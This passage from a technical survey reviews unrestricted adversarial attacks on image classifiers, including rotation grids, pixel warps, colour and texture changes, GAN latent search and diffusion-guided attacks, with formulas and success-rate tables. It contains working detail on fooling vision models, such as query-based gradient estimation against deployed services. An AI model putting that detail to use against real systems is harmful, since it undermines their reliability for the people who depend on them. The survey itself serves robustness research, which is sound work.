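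This guarantee is far from practical for image classifiers. For a very simple family with d = 10 and δ = 0.05, 100,000 inputs of each kind give ε\* ≈ 0.1, so the classifier refuses at most 10% of normal inputs and errs on at most 20% of test inputs. With d = 1,000,000, a reasonable value for a neural network, the same ε\* requires about 20 billion inputs of each kind. Better analysis could reduce the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid an error of order √(d/n) in the worst case.

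The algorithm's other assumptions are also demanding. It needs a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors in the family, which neural network training does not guarantee. The family must also contain the true rule. If its best member errs on up to 2% of inputs, a second lower bound implies that no learner can guarantee both quantities below 5%. The algorithm also needs a batch of inputs to inspect, so it does not suit applications that must label each photograph as it arrives.

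The group's experiments used a simplified variant of Rejectron that trains one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refuses to classify those that clearly belong to the test set. The task was to recognise eight handwritten lowercase letters. One experiment mixed normal letters with thousands of near copies of a few misclassified ones. The existing method SelectiveNet, which fixes its refusal rule in advance, got all the copies wrong, while the simplified algorithm refused most of them and kept its error low. In the other experiment, half of the letters were capitals, and the algorithm refused most of the capitals. These refusals satisfy the guarantee, but people can read capitals, and unrestricted adversarial examples are by definition images that people can label.

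## Experiments that recolour, warp and retexture photographs

Many of the first attacks without a norm limit used transformations that rarely change what people recognise in an image, such as tilting a digit or altering the colours in a photograph of a dog. The attacker starts with a labelled photograph and searches for settings of the transformation at which the classifier fails. The altered image keeps the original's label, as in a norm-bounded attack, but someone has to choose the transformation and decide how far it may go. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used classifiers that are now old.

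### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each image by up to 30° either way and shifted it by up to about 10% of its width and height. Only these limits keep the image plausible. The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so trying a whole grid is feasible. Their grid combined 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, for 775 combinations, and required only the target classifier's outputs. They compared the grid with the worst of ten random settings and with a white-box search that followed the gradient for 200 steps.

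The attacks targeted a small convolutional network for MNIST and two ResNets (a common family of very deep convolutional networks) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows their accuracy under attack.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One random setting | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| 200 gradient steps | 80% | 63% | 63% |
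| Full grid | 26% | 3% | 31% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search surprisingly did only about as well as a single random try, even though following the gradient is close to the best an attacker can do inside a norm limit. Plots of the loss against angle and shift show many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. Surviving a gradient-based rotation attack is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is robust. Surviving a grid search is much better evidence, because the grid covers the allowed range fairly densely.

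Rotation also pushes part of the photograph out of the frame and leaves empty corners, which the group filled with black. To find out whether the lost content caused the errors, they put each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on these pictures. The ImageNet network's accuracy against the grid was even lower, at 15%. However, networks trained with black corners lost significant accuracy on images whose corners were filled with reflections of the picture, and vice versa.

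Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised accuracy against the grid to 59% on CIFAR-10 but only to 33% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image worked better and reached 53% on ImageNet.

Some newer models are still sensitive to one-pixel shifts or to rotation. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on far larger image collections than earlier models. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the model's internal representation of about 40% of test images, though a changed representation need not produce a wrong label. Their method reduced the share of images on which a one-pixel shift could fool such models to below 5%, but lowered accuracy by 1%. Rotation also causes errors in some vision-language models, which take images and answer in text.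 The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3 made such errors and that fine-tuning on rotated images fully corrected them.

### Smooth warps

A rotation moves every pixel according to one rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let each pixel move separately. Their attack, stAdv, searches for a displacement field f, which gives every pixel p of the new image a displacement (Δu, Δv) pointing to the place in the original that supplies its value. If that place falls between pixels, the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest. The new image then varies smoothly with f, and an attacker with white-box access can use gradients to minimise

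$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x,f)+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

The first term is small when the classifier chooses the wrong class that the attacker wants. The second adds up the differences between each pixel's displacement and those of its neighbours 𝒩(p), so it penalises only uneven movement, and τ sets its weight. Sliding the whole picture sideways adds no penalty, however large the pixel distance, while tearing an edge apart adds a large one.

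These targeted attacks succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on three MNIST networks and about 99% of the time on two CIFAR-10 networks. The displacements were largest near the edges of objects. The group tested how visible the warps were with 600 images from an ImageNet-compatible set. Workers saw an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the warped version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. This is good evidence that people don't notice the warps at a glance, but the workers did not have to say what the pictures showed.

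The warped images also fooled networks trained on norm-bounded adversarial examples 28% to 50% of the time, depending on the network, while two norm-bounded attacks succeeded at most 23% of the time. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours before classification restored many correct labels, but when Xiao and colleagues included the averaging in the attack, its success rate returned to nearly 100%.

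This kind of attack no longer requires white-box access. *STBA* (2024) describes how to find a displacement field by estimating the gradient from queries.

Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, used a warp that is more flexible than a rigid rotation but more constrained than a free warp. Their attack pulls three points on the image's border towards the centre, each by its own factor, and computes a perspective warp from their new positions. To keep the image plausible, they limited the factors and added a discriminator, a network trained to tell warped images from originals. The attack follows the gradient of the target's loss, which normally requires white-box access, although they call it black-box.

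The attack by Naderi and colleagues left 7% accuracy on MNIST, where the rotation grid left 26%, but on CIFAR-10 it left 8% and the grid left 3%. Much of the effect seems to come from making the picture smaller. Using the same average factor at all three points, with no further search, reduced the CIFAR-10 ResNet's accuracy from 91% to 14%. On Fashion-MNIST, random factors lowered accuracy more than the optimised ones for one of the two networks, which is consistent with the trouble that Engstrom and colleagues had with gradients. Naderi and colleagues did ask 11 volunteers to label images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 98% of the MNIST images and 89% of those from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

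### Shifting hue and saturation

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) objected that rotated pictures can look unnatural because of their black borders and tilted objects. They changed colours instead, reasoning that people identify objects mainly by shape. Their attack uses HSV, which describes a pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue amounts).

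Take an orange-brown pixel with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2. Its value is 0.8. Its saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest amounts divided by the largest, (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. Since red is the largest, its hue is

$$H=\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{0.4-0.2}{0.8-0.2}\approx 0.056.$$

Adding 0.5 to the hue gives 0.556. When the colour is converted back, the largest amount is still 0.8 and the smallest is still 0.2, because value and saturation have not changed. The new hue lies one third of the way from cyan (0.5) to blue (0.667). Between those two hues, blue is the largest amount, red is the smallest, and green falls steadily from the largest to the smallest, so green is 0.8 − 0.6/3 = 0.6.

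| | Red | Green | Blue | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The pixel is now light blue, but its HSV value is unchanged. Two of its three RGB numbers have changed by 0.6, about 38 times the usual limit of 4/255. If every pixel in a 224 × 224 photograph changed this way, the ℓ2 distance would be about 195, five times that of the brightened dog.

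Value differs from the brightness people see, though. Pure yellow and pure blue are half a turn apart on the colour wheel and both have a value of 1, but the yellow looks much lighter. A hue shift can therefore change the visible pattern of light and dark, which the method is supposed to preserve.

Hosseini and Poovendran shift every pixel's hue by one random amount and its saturation by another. They try up to 1,000 combinations and stop when the classifier mislabels the image. The allowed saturation shift starts at zero and grows with each try, which favours less garish images. The attack needs only the classifier's label for each try.

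On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, an older convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. Its first try, which changes only the hue, fooled the network on more than 14% of the images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A version of VGG16 trained on both ordinary and colour-shifted images was still 69.1% accurate under attack.

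Adjusting only two numbers gives an attacker little control over which wrong label the classifier chooses. The targeted version of the attack succeeded 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020) tried it on ImageNet in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* and succeeded 1.2% of the time.

Hosseini and Poovendran relied on their own judgement that the objects stayed recognisable. Fazlija and colleagues later collected human ratings of several colour attacks, beginning with this one.

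### Keeping the colours believable

A uniform hue shift that turns a wall blue may also turn a face green. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, therefore treat parts of the picture differently. A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a type of object or surface, first finds people, vegetation, water and sky. The attack then works in Lab, a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour. It keeps lightness fixed throughout and applies these rules:

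- People keep their original colours.
- Vegetation may take colours between green and yellow.
- Water and sky may take colours between green and blue.
- Everything else may take any colour.

The program tries random colour changes within these ranges, first weak ones and then stronger ones, until the classifier's answer changes. Like the hue and saturation attack, it needs only query access.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, ColorFool changed a ResNet-50's answer 92% of the time. The same altered images changed the answer of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, 59% of the time, against 77% for the hue and saturation attack. When the images were made to fool AlexNet and then tested on ResNet-50, the rates were 11% for ColorFool and 36% for the hue and saturation attack. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the gap to the cruder attack also recolouring regions on which classifiers rely. Keeping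 the colours believable therefore made the attack less likely to transfer to another network. These success rates count all changed answers, including those on photographs the classifier had already got wrong, so they are not strictly error rates.

The group checked realism with NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate an image's quality. ColorFool's ImageNet pictures scored 5.24 and the originals 5.23. But a version of the attack without the region rules, whose colours the group calls unrealistic, also scored about 5.24, so the NIMA scores evidently didn't reflect the difference in realism that the rules were meant to make.

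Bhattad and colleagues replaced handwritten rules with a network that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness channel, a few colour hints and a mask marking where the hints apply. In their attack, cAdv, a white-box attacker keeps the lightness and the network's weights fixed and adjusts the hints and mask by gradient descent until the target classifier gives a chosen wrong label. Some hints start as the original's true colours in places where the colouring network is confident, such as a road, which is almost certainly grey. Objects that come in many colours, such as umbrellas, are freer to change.

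On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, cAdv succeeded more than 99% of the time against ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG19. Its images made against ResNet-50 also fooled the other two about 30% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for stAdv's. In a side-by-side test like Xiao's, but with three seconds of viewing, workers preferred the most realistic version of cAdv to the original 47.6% of the time. They preferred the version that kept the fewest true colours 42.7% of the time, but that version survived JPEG compression more often.

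The researchers also tried changing the colouring network's weights, without any hints. The colours were no longer realistic. To make a classifier label a car as a tench, a type of fish, the process turned the grey road blue. Pictures altered to be classified as "golf cart" took on a green tint. These changes suggest that the classifiers had learned to associate fish with water and golf carts with grass.

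### Colours taken from real photographs

ColorFool's rules cover four kinds of region, and someone had to pick them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took their colours from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which every region has a label. For each of 150 kinds of object or surface, they built a library of 20 colour distributions that occur in real pictures. An attack then proceeds as follows:

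1. Segment the photograph and draw a colour distribution from the library for each kind of region.
2. Combine the draws, weighted by area, into one target distribution for the whole picture.
3. Compute a 3 × 3 matrix and an offset that together give the photograph's colours the target's average and covariance.
4. Repeat this for 50 sets of draws and keep the one that most misleads a substitute classifier.
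5. Adjust the matrix slightly, using the substitute's gradient.
6. Run the whole procedure ten times and keep the best result.

Because a single matrix recolours every pixel, each region only approximately receives the colours drawn for it. Natural Color Fool is a transfer attack, so it needs no access to the target model.

The next table shows how often three other networks mislabelled images made with ResNet-18 as the substitute. The 1,000 originals came from an ImageNet-compatible set. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and is designed quite differently from ResNet-18.

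| Images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 11.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 46.9% | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| ColorFool | 27.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| cAdv | 40.8% | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% |

Yuan and colleagues did not subtract ordinary errors, so the other rows need to be compared with the first. Most of ColorFool's 9.2% on DeiT-S comes from mistakes that the network would have made anyway. Natural Color Fool is clearly ahead on the two convolutional networks but only slightly ahead of cAdv on the transformer. On defended models, the group found that it had a similar advantage over earlier colour attacks.

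Random recolouring alone produced about two fifths of the rise in errors seen under the full attack. VGG-19 got 11.4% of the unaltered photographs wrong. Its error rate rose to 30.9% when the group used random colours from the library without consulting any substitute, and to 57.7% under the full attack, with Inception-v3 as the substitute.

This experiment also had no human study. The recoloured pictures scored 4.36 on NIMA's aesthetic scale and the originals 4.46, but the ColorFool results are a reason not to rely on those scores.

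Later attacks replaced fixed colour transformations with diffusion models and improved transfer further. *TRAIL* (2025) reports higher average transfer than earlier unrestricted attacks, including DiffAttack, the diffusion-based method that was previously the strongest.

### Borrowing texture

Bhattad and colleagues' second attack, tAdv, adds texture from one picture to another. To measure texture they pass an image through VGG19 and compute

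$$G^{m,n}_{ij}(I)=\sum_{p} f^{m}_{i,p}(I)\,\tilde f^{\,n}_{j,p}(I),$$

where the first factor is the response of filter i in layer m at position p, and the second is the response of filter j in the next chosen layer n, enlarged to the same grid. The sum records which responses tend to occur together but discards where they occur, so two pictures of gravel can have similar values even if no stone is in the same place.

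The attacker changes the pixels of the victim image to bring these numbers closer to those of a source image, while also pushing the target classifier towards the chosen wrong class. The attack needs white-box access. The best source was the image from the wrong class that most resembled the victim image in the network's features. Random sources also worked but left visible artefacts. Nothing strictly limits the change, and with too much texture the photograph begins to look like a painting. Plausibility therefore depends on using a similar source and stopping early, after 14 optimisation steps in the standard version.

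tAdv fooled the same three networks as cAdv 98% to 99.8% of the time. Workers preferred its images to the originals in 43.3% of comparisons at the mildest setting and 40.6% at the strongest, so people spotted them more often than cAdv's best. As with stAdv and cAdv, the workers judged whether the images looked realistic, not what they showed. This omission matters more for tAdv because its texture comes from the class that the classifier is meant to choose by mistake.

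### What a test of one transformation can establish

If a classifier's answer changes when only the hue of a photograph is changed, hue is the likely cause. The cause is rarely as clear with pixel attacks or pictures generated from scratch. Edits can have side effects, since rotations leave empty corners and hue shifts alter apparent brightness, but researchers can check for these, as Engstrom and colleagues did with the larger canvas.

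These tests also bear on whether norm robustness is a first step towards general robustness, since it gave little or no protection against rotations and colour shifts. With norm-bounded adversarial training, accuracy against the rotation grid rose from 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 26% to 1% on MNIST. ColorFool succeeded 99.9% of the time against a CIFAR-10 network that combined adversarial training with another defence.

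Training on a particular transformation helps much more, but these experiments show a benefit only against that transformation. Hosseini and Poovendran expected their colour-trained network to remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve an image's meaning, but they did not test any. One response is to test more kinds of change. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, tests current vision-language models on many kinds of visual corruption and finds that robustness does not simply follow from a model's size. Even a perfect score on such a benchmark would not show how a model handles a change the benchmark leaves out, and an attacker could look for one.

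## Experiments that generate adversarial images with GANs and diffusion models

An attacker with a generative model can search the images it can produce for one that the target classifier gets wrong, without needing a list of permitted edits. However, the correct label is uncertain, since the generator may not have drawn what the attacker asked for. In the early experiments, researchers paid people to check the images. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 produce far better images, but the papers rely mainly on automated measures, so their success rates are harder to interpret.

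### Searching a GAN's latent space

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. The generator turns a latent code into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Song and colleagues used a type called AC-GAN, whose generator g also takes a class label, so combining the label 3 with different codes produces different images of a 3. An auxiliary classifier c learns to recognise the class of each image and helps train the generator to produce the requested class.

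To attack a target classifier f, the group chose an intended class y_s and a wrong label y_t, drew a random starting code z⁰, and searched for the code z that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f(y_t\mid g(z,y_s))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}-\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)).$$

The left-hand term falls as the target becomes more confident in the wrong label. The middle term is zero while each of the code's m numbers stays within ε of its starting value, and it grows once any of them moves farther. This term keeps the images varied, since without it every search for a given class might end at the same picture. The right-hand term falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the intended class. Because the auxiliary classifier is also a neural network, odd images can fool it too, so people still have to look at the results.

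Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with the linear argument that Goodfellow and colleagues used for norm-bounded attacks, but they apply it to the latent code instead of the pixels.

The table shows results against three adversarially trained networks. For each pair of intended class and wrong label, the group made 100 images that the network misclassified as that label. The last column gives the share of these images in which a majority of five workers saw the intended class.

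| Target | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success rate of PGD | Success rate of the latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet, SVHN house numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| ResNet, CelebA faces labelled female or male | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The PGD column shows only that the networks resist small changes to varying degrees. It isn't a fair baseline, because PGD could cause any wrong label but had to stay within a norm limit.

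The errors were also fairly specific to one network. Song and colleagues tested other MNIST classifiers on the images that people confirmed Mądry's network had misclassified. An ordinary ResNet labelled 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% of normal digits. When the attack also added a little noise to each pixel, the ResNet's accuracy fell to 73.8%.

### Why a norm certificate does not cover these images

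Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST classifiers with certificates. The stronger classifier's certificate guarantees that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can succeed on more than 5.8% of test digits. Against this classifier, they generated 1,000 misclassified images for each digit, and people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. For the weaker classifier, the figure was 86.6%. Images intended as 1s did much worse than the rest, with people seeing a 1 in only 57.3% of them for the stronger classifier and 48.3% for the weaker one.

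None of this contradicts the certificates, which cover only small boxes around particular digits. A newly drawn digit will almost never be in one of those boxes. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured this for their own GAN attack. They picked ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set and searched for the closest training image. Even the closest match had a pixel that differed by 0.838, more than eight times the certified limit. (The certificates are for test digits, but there is little reason to expect those to be much closer.)

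Song and colleagues therefore say they have not broken the defence, which was built for a different threat model. Comparing 88.8% with 5.8% also doesn't show how much stronger the new attack is. The 5.8% is a share of test digits, while the 88.8% is a share of images chosen because the classifier had already failed on them.

An attacker could get similar success from PGD by raising its limit, but the changes would be more visible. With a limit of 0.2 per pixel, PGD fooled the stronger certified classifier 83.5% of the time. The generated digits were less conspicuous than PGD's, but most were still easy to spot. When workers saw an attacked digit next to a real one, they picked out the attacked digit 87.6% of the time for PGD and 78.2% for the generated images, compared with 50% for guessing.

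### StyleGAN's controls

In an AC-GAN, a small change to the latent code can alter the whole picture. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses StyleGAN for finer control. StyleGAN generates high-resolution photographic images and has separate variables for different kinds of change. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the *style* variables of the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, those of the middle layers select the furniture, and those of the bottom layers affect colours and materials. The *noise* variables change only fine details.

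The attack starts from a generated image and adjusts the style or noise variables by signed gradient steps, as PGD does with pixels. When any wrong label counts as success, the attack steers the image toward the class that the target classifier initially ranked last, and it usually takes two to ten steps.

Three workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked pictures of scenes, cars and cats. Their majority vote matched the intended class for 98.7% of the pictures made with style attacks and 99.7% of those made with noise attacks. Workers took 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN pictures for real photographs, compared with 70.8% after a style attack and 74.3% after a noise attack, so the attacks made the pictures only slightly less realistic.

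The group did not run this label check on its other main task, classifying faces as male or female. In that task, the attack removed some men's beards and made some women's faces look more masculine. These edits are a reasonable way to change the classifier's answer, but they may also have changed whether some people would label the face male or female.

The images also lowered the accuracy of a certified ImageNet classifier, from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% on noise-based attacks and 21.7% on style-based ones. The classifier used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote and gives a guarantee in the ℓ2 norm.

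Adversarial training on these pictures slightly raised accuracy on clean images, from 88.9% to 89.5% for scenes and from 95.7% to 96.2% for faces. Training on Song and colleagues' images lowered clean accuracy by more than a percentage point on all three of their datasets. The gains are consistent with Stutz and colleagues' view that errors on realistic images are essentially failures of generalisation, but at about half a point they are weak evidence for it.

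### A generator that adapts to its target

Both of these attacks keep the generator fixed and search over its inputs. Dunn and colleagues instead retrain the generator against a particular classifier. The retrained generator then produces each new adversarial image in a single pass, while Song's search takes 100 to 500 steps.

The difficulty is that the generator now has two goals, drawing realistic digits and fooling the target. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients during training from scratch and found that they came to point in nearly opposite directions. They made three changes in response:

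- They trained the generator on realism alone before introducing the attack.
- They reduced the reward for an image that was already realistic enough or already misclassified.
- They applied the attack loss only at randomly chosen steps and trained for realism alone at the others.

Dunn and colleagues attacked the stronger of the certified MNIST classifiers that Song had attacked, and people still saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled it. As a baseline, they drew digits from the GAN before this retraining and kept those that the classifier did not label as the intended digit. This produced far fewer images, and people saw the intended digit in only 66% of them. In the rest, the generator had failed to draw the digit it was supposed to.

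Adversarial training quickly stopped Song's attack but was much less effective against the retrained generator. In each round, the researchers retrained the generator to attack the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training set and continued training the classifier. After 30 rounds, a newly retrained generator could still fool the classifier more than 80% of the time. These rates count all misclassified images, whether or not people would agree with the intended label. A classifier can learn to correct the errors that a fixed generator can reach, but retraining the generator produces new ones.

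Dunn and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet with BigGAN, then the best generator for that dataset. The attack fooled a ResNet-152 classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps. The targeted version typically made the images much worse. Their Inception Score, an automated measure of quality on which higher is better, fell from 70 to about 12, roughly the level of GANs in 2017. Attacks produced convincing large photographs only after better generators became available.

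### How a classifier's gradient steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from images to which its trainers have added noise. At noise level t, the noisy image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Many current models do this to a compressed code of the image and decode it at the end.

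A classifier can influence the outcome along the way. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

The diffusion model provides the first term on the right, which points towards realistic images, and a classifier provides the second, which points towards images of class y. Classifier guidance adds the classifier's gradient at each step to steer the process towards images of that class.

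An attack sets the two against each other. The diffusion model receives the true class, say "dog", while the target classifier's gradient pulls towards "cat". Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, write the altered step as

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla\log p_f(y_t\mid\bar x_{t-1}),$$

where x̄ is the result of normal denoising towards the true class, p_f is the target's probability for the wrong label y_t, σₜ² is the noise variance at that step and s sets the strength of the attack. The remaining steps then continue to denoise the altered image, which tends to remove unnatural traces of the pull.

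One complication is that the target learned from clean images and gives unreliable gradients on half-finished, noisy ones. Many attacks therefore show it an estimate of the finished picture,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. This works better late in the process. When ᾱₜ is 0.01, an error in the predicted noise becomes about ten times larger in the estimate. At 0.25 the factor is only 1.7.

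### Four ways to keep the content

Guidance alone generates a new image of a dog rather than altering a given photograph. To start from a photograph, most of these attacks use DDIM inversion. DDIM denoises without adding fresh randomness, so a program can run it backwards to turn the photograph into a noisy code. Denoising that code normally nearly recovers the photograph. The attacker then changes the code.

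Newer work uses four methods as reference points, including AdvDiff and DiffAttack. AdvDiff starts from random noise and uses adversarial guidance to generate an image. It has no original image to preserve, so only the class label constrains the content. DiffAttack inverts a photograph through the last few diffusion steps and changes the resulting code, which preserves most of the layout. It also tries to disrupt the attention mechanism that the diffusion model uses to connect words in the prompt to parts of the picture.

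ACA likewise optimises an inverted code. Computing the exact gradient through every denoising step would take a lot of memory, so ACA treats the whole chain as multiplying the gradient by a constant. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this shortcut the skip gradient and find that ACA's images often lose the structure of the original.

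The last method draws samples instead of optimising a code. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, describe such an attack, apparently the one that other papers call AdvPP. It samples images x with probability proportional to

$$e^{-c\,\mathcal{L}(x,\,y_t)}\times p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}}).$$

The left factor is large when the target gives x the wrong label y_t, and the right factor is large when x is close to the original. For the right factor, the method uses a diffusion model that reconstructs the original, so x counts as close if that model is likely to produce it. Using ordinary pixel distance there would produce small-change attacks instead. In practice, sampling again means adding the target's gradient at each denoising step. The method differs from AdvDiff in that its diffusion model is tied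 to one photograph instead of a whole class.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What preserves the content |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | Each denoising step, starting from random noise | The class label only |
| DiffAttack | The code of a partly inverted photograph, and the model's attention | A short inversion that keeps the layout |
| ACA | The noisy code of a photograph | Starting from that photograph's own code |
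| AdvPP | Each denoising step, as part of random sampling | A diffusion model that reconstructs the photograph |

### Separating resemblance from attack strength

Jiang and colleagues base their own method, APA, on the observation that a slight change to one of these codes can produce a noticeably different picture. An attack that optimises resemblance and misclassification together tends to improve one and worsen the other. The researchers borrow from preference alignment, which usually means tuning a generator towards pictures that people like. In APA, the preferences are the attacker's two goals, which the method handles one after the other.

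APA first fine-tunes a small set of added weights (LoRA) on the single photograph under attack, so that the model draws something close to that photograph even when its starting code changes. The second stage inverts the photograph into a starting code and adjusts that code over ten rounds to raise the loss of a substitute classifier, keeping it within a fixed distance of its initial value. Two additions help the result transfer to other classifiers. The substitute directly guides the last ten denoising steps, and APA averages the gradient over estimates of the picture taken at several steps.

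APA has two versions. APA-SG uses ACA's skip gradient, while APA-GC computes the gradient through the whole chain and saves memory by recalculating intermediate results when needed.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, six convolutional networks and four transformers. The table gives results with ResNet-50 as the substitute model, averaged over the other nine models. A lower LPIPS or higher SSIM means the image is more similar to the original.

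| Attack | Success on other models | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 41.9% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| APA-SG | 75.3% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| APA-GC | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| APA-GC, changing the prompt's code instead | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The success rates include ordinary mistakes, which average 6.8% on the untouched photographs. APA-GC improves on ACA in every column, so its higher success rate doesn't simply come from larger changes. The two goals still conflict, though, because the version in the last row, whose pictures stay closest to the originals, has a success rate 26 points lower.

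Nearly all the improvement is in transfer. Without the two additions, APA-SG already fooled the substitute 96.8% of the time but fooled other models only 48.3% of the time. Transfer still depends on which models are involved. Images made with ResNet-50 fooled another ResNet 98.4% of the time but fooled Swin-B, a transformer, 63.8% of the time.

### ScoreAdv

ScoreAdv, Huang and Tang's attack, uses the guided step given above to steer the picture towards a chosen wrong label. After producing a picture, it adds noise again, nudges the noisy version towards that label and repeats the process. With the standard settings of 1,000 steps and three rounds, each picture takes 3,000 denoising steps, but the diffusion model needs no extra training. ScoreAdv can also insert parts of a reference photograph, which it chooses with a class activation map.

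The targets were five convolutional networks, three transformers and two MLP-Mixers (networks that use neither convolution nor attention). With ResNet-50 as the substitute, ScoreAdv succeeded 97.6% of the time on that network and an average of 51.2% on the other nine. On the same nine, AdvDiff averaged 49.7% and DiffAttack 45.6%. ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff was larger with VGG19 as the substitute, 50.9% to 43.7%.

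ScoreAdv's reported FID of 44.9, LPIPS of 0.124 and SSIM of 0.83 are all slightly better than those of the next best method, an earlier diffusion attack called AdvDiffuser. The LPIPS and SSIM figures can only apply to the version that uses a reference photograph, not to the images ScoreAdv generates from scratch. Stronger guidance raised the success rate but eventually damaged the images.

A 51% success rate for ScoreAdv should not be ranked below APA's 88%. ScoreAdv aims for a chosen wrong label, while APA accepts any.

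### Querying the target during denoising

Transfer attacks depend on the substitute making similar mistakes to the target. Chen and colleagues avoid this by querying the target itself as the picture takes shape. Their attack sees only the target's class probabilities, so it has to estimate the gradient. It adds a small random change u to the code, decodes the picture and checks whether the probability of a wrong class has risen. In one version, called Latent-ZOsignSGD, the estimate after q random changes is

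$$\hat g=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{q\,\eta}\,u_k,$$

where S is the log-probability of the leading wrong class and η is the size of the change. A direction that raises S counts positively, one that lowers it counts negatively, and the code moves according to the signs of the total.

The attack inverts a photograph through the last five of 20 steps. It then changes the code six times, once at the start and once after each of those five steps. Each change uses up to 60 queries, for a maximum of 360 per photograph. A larger query budget allows 720.

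Chen and colleagues report remaining accuracy instead of success, averaged over eleven classifiers. These labelled 89.4% of the untouched photographs correctly.

| Attack | Queries to the target per image | Remaining accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | none | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | none | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA-GC | none | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | up to 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
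| Latent-ZOsignSGD | up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |

The untouched photographs had an FID of 57.8 because they also differ from the reference set, so the new query attack adds only about two points. This is a real advantage over APA-GC, but the accuracy figures compare attacks with different access to the target model. APA-GC works on models it has never queried, and one set of its images can be used against many models. The query attack makes a new image for each target and needs a service that returns probabilities and does not block hundreds of near-identical requests.

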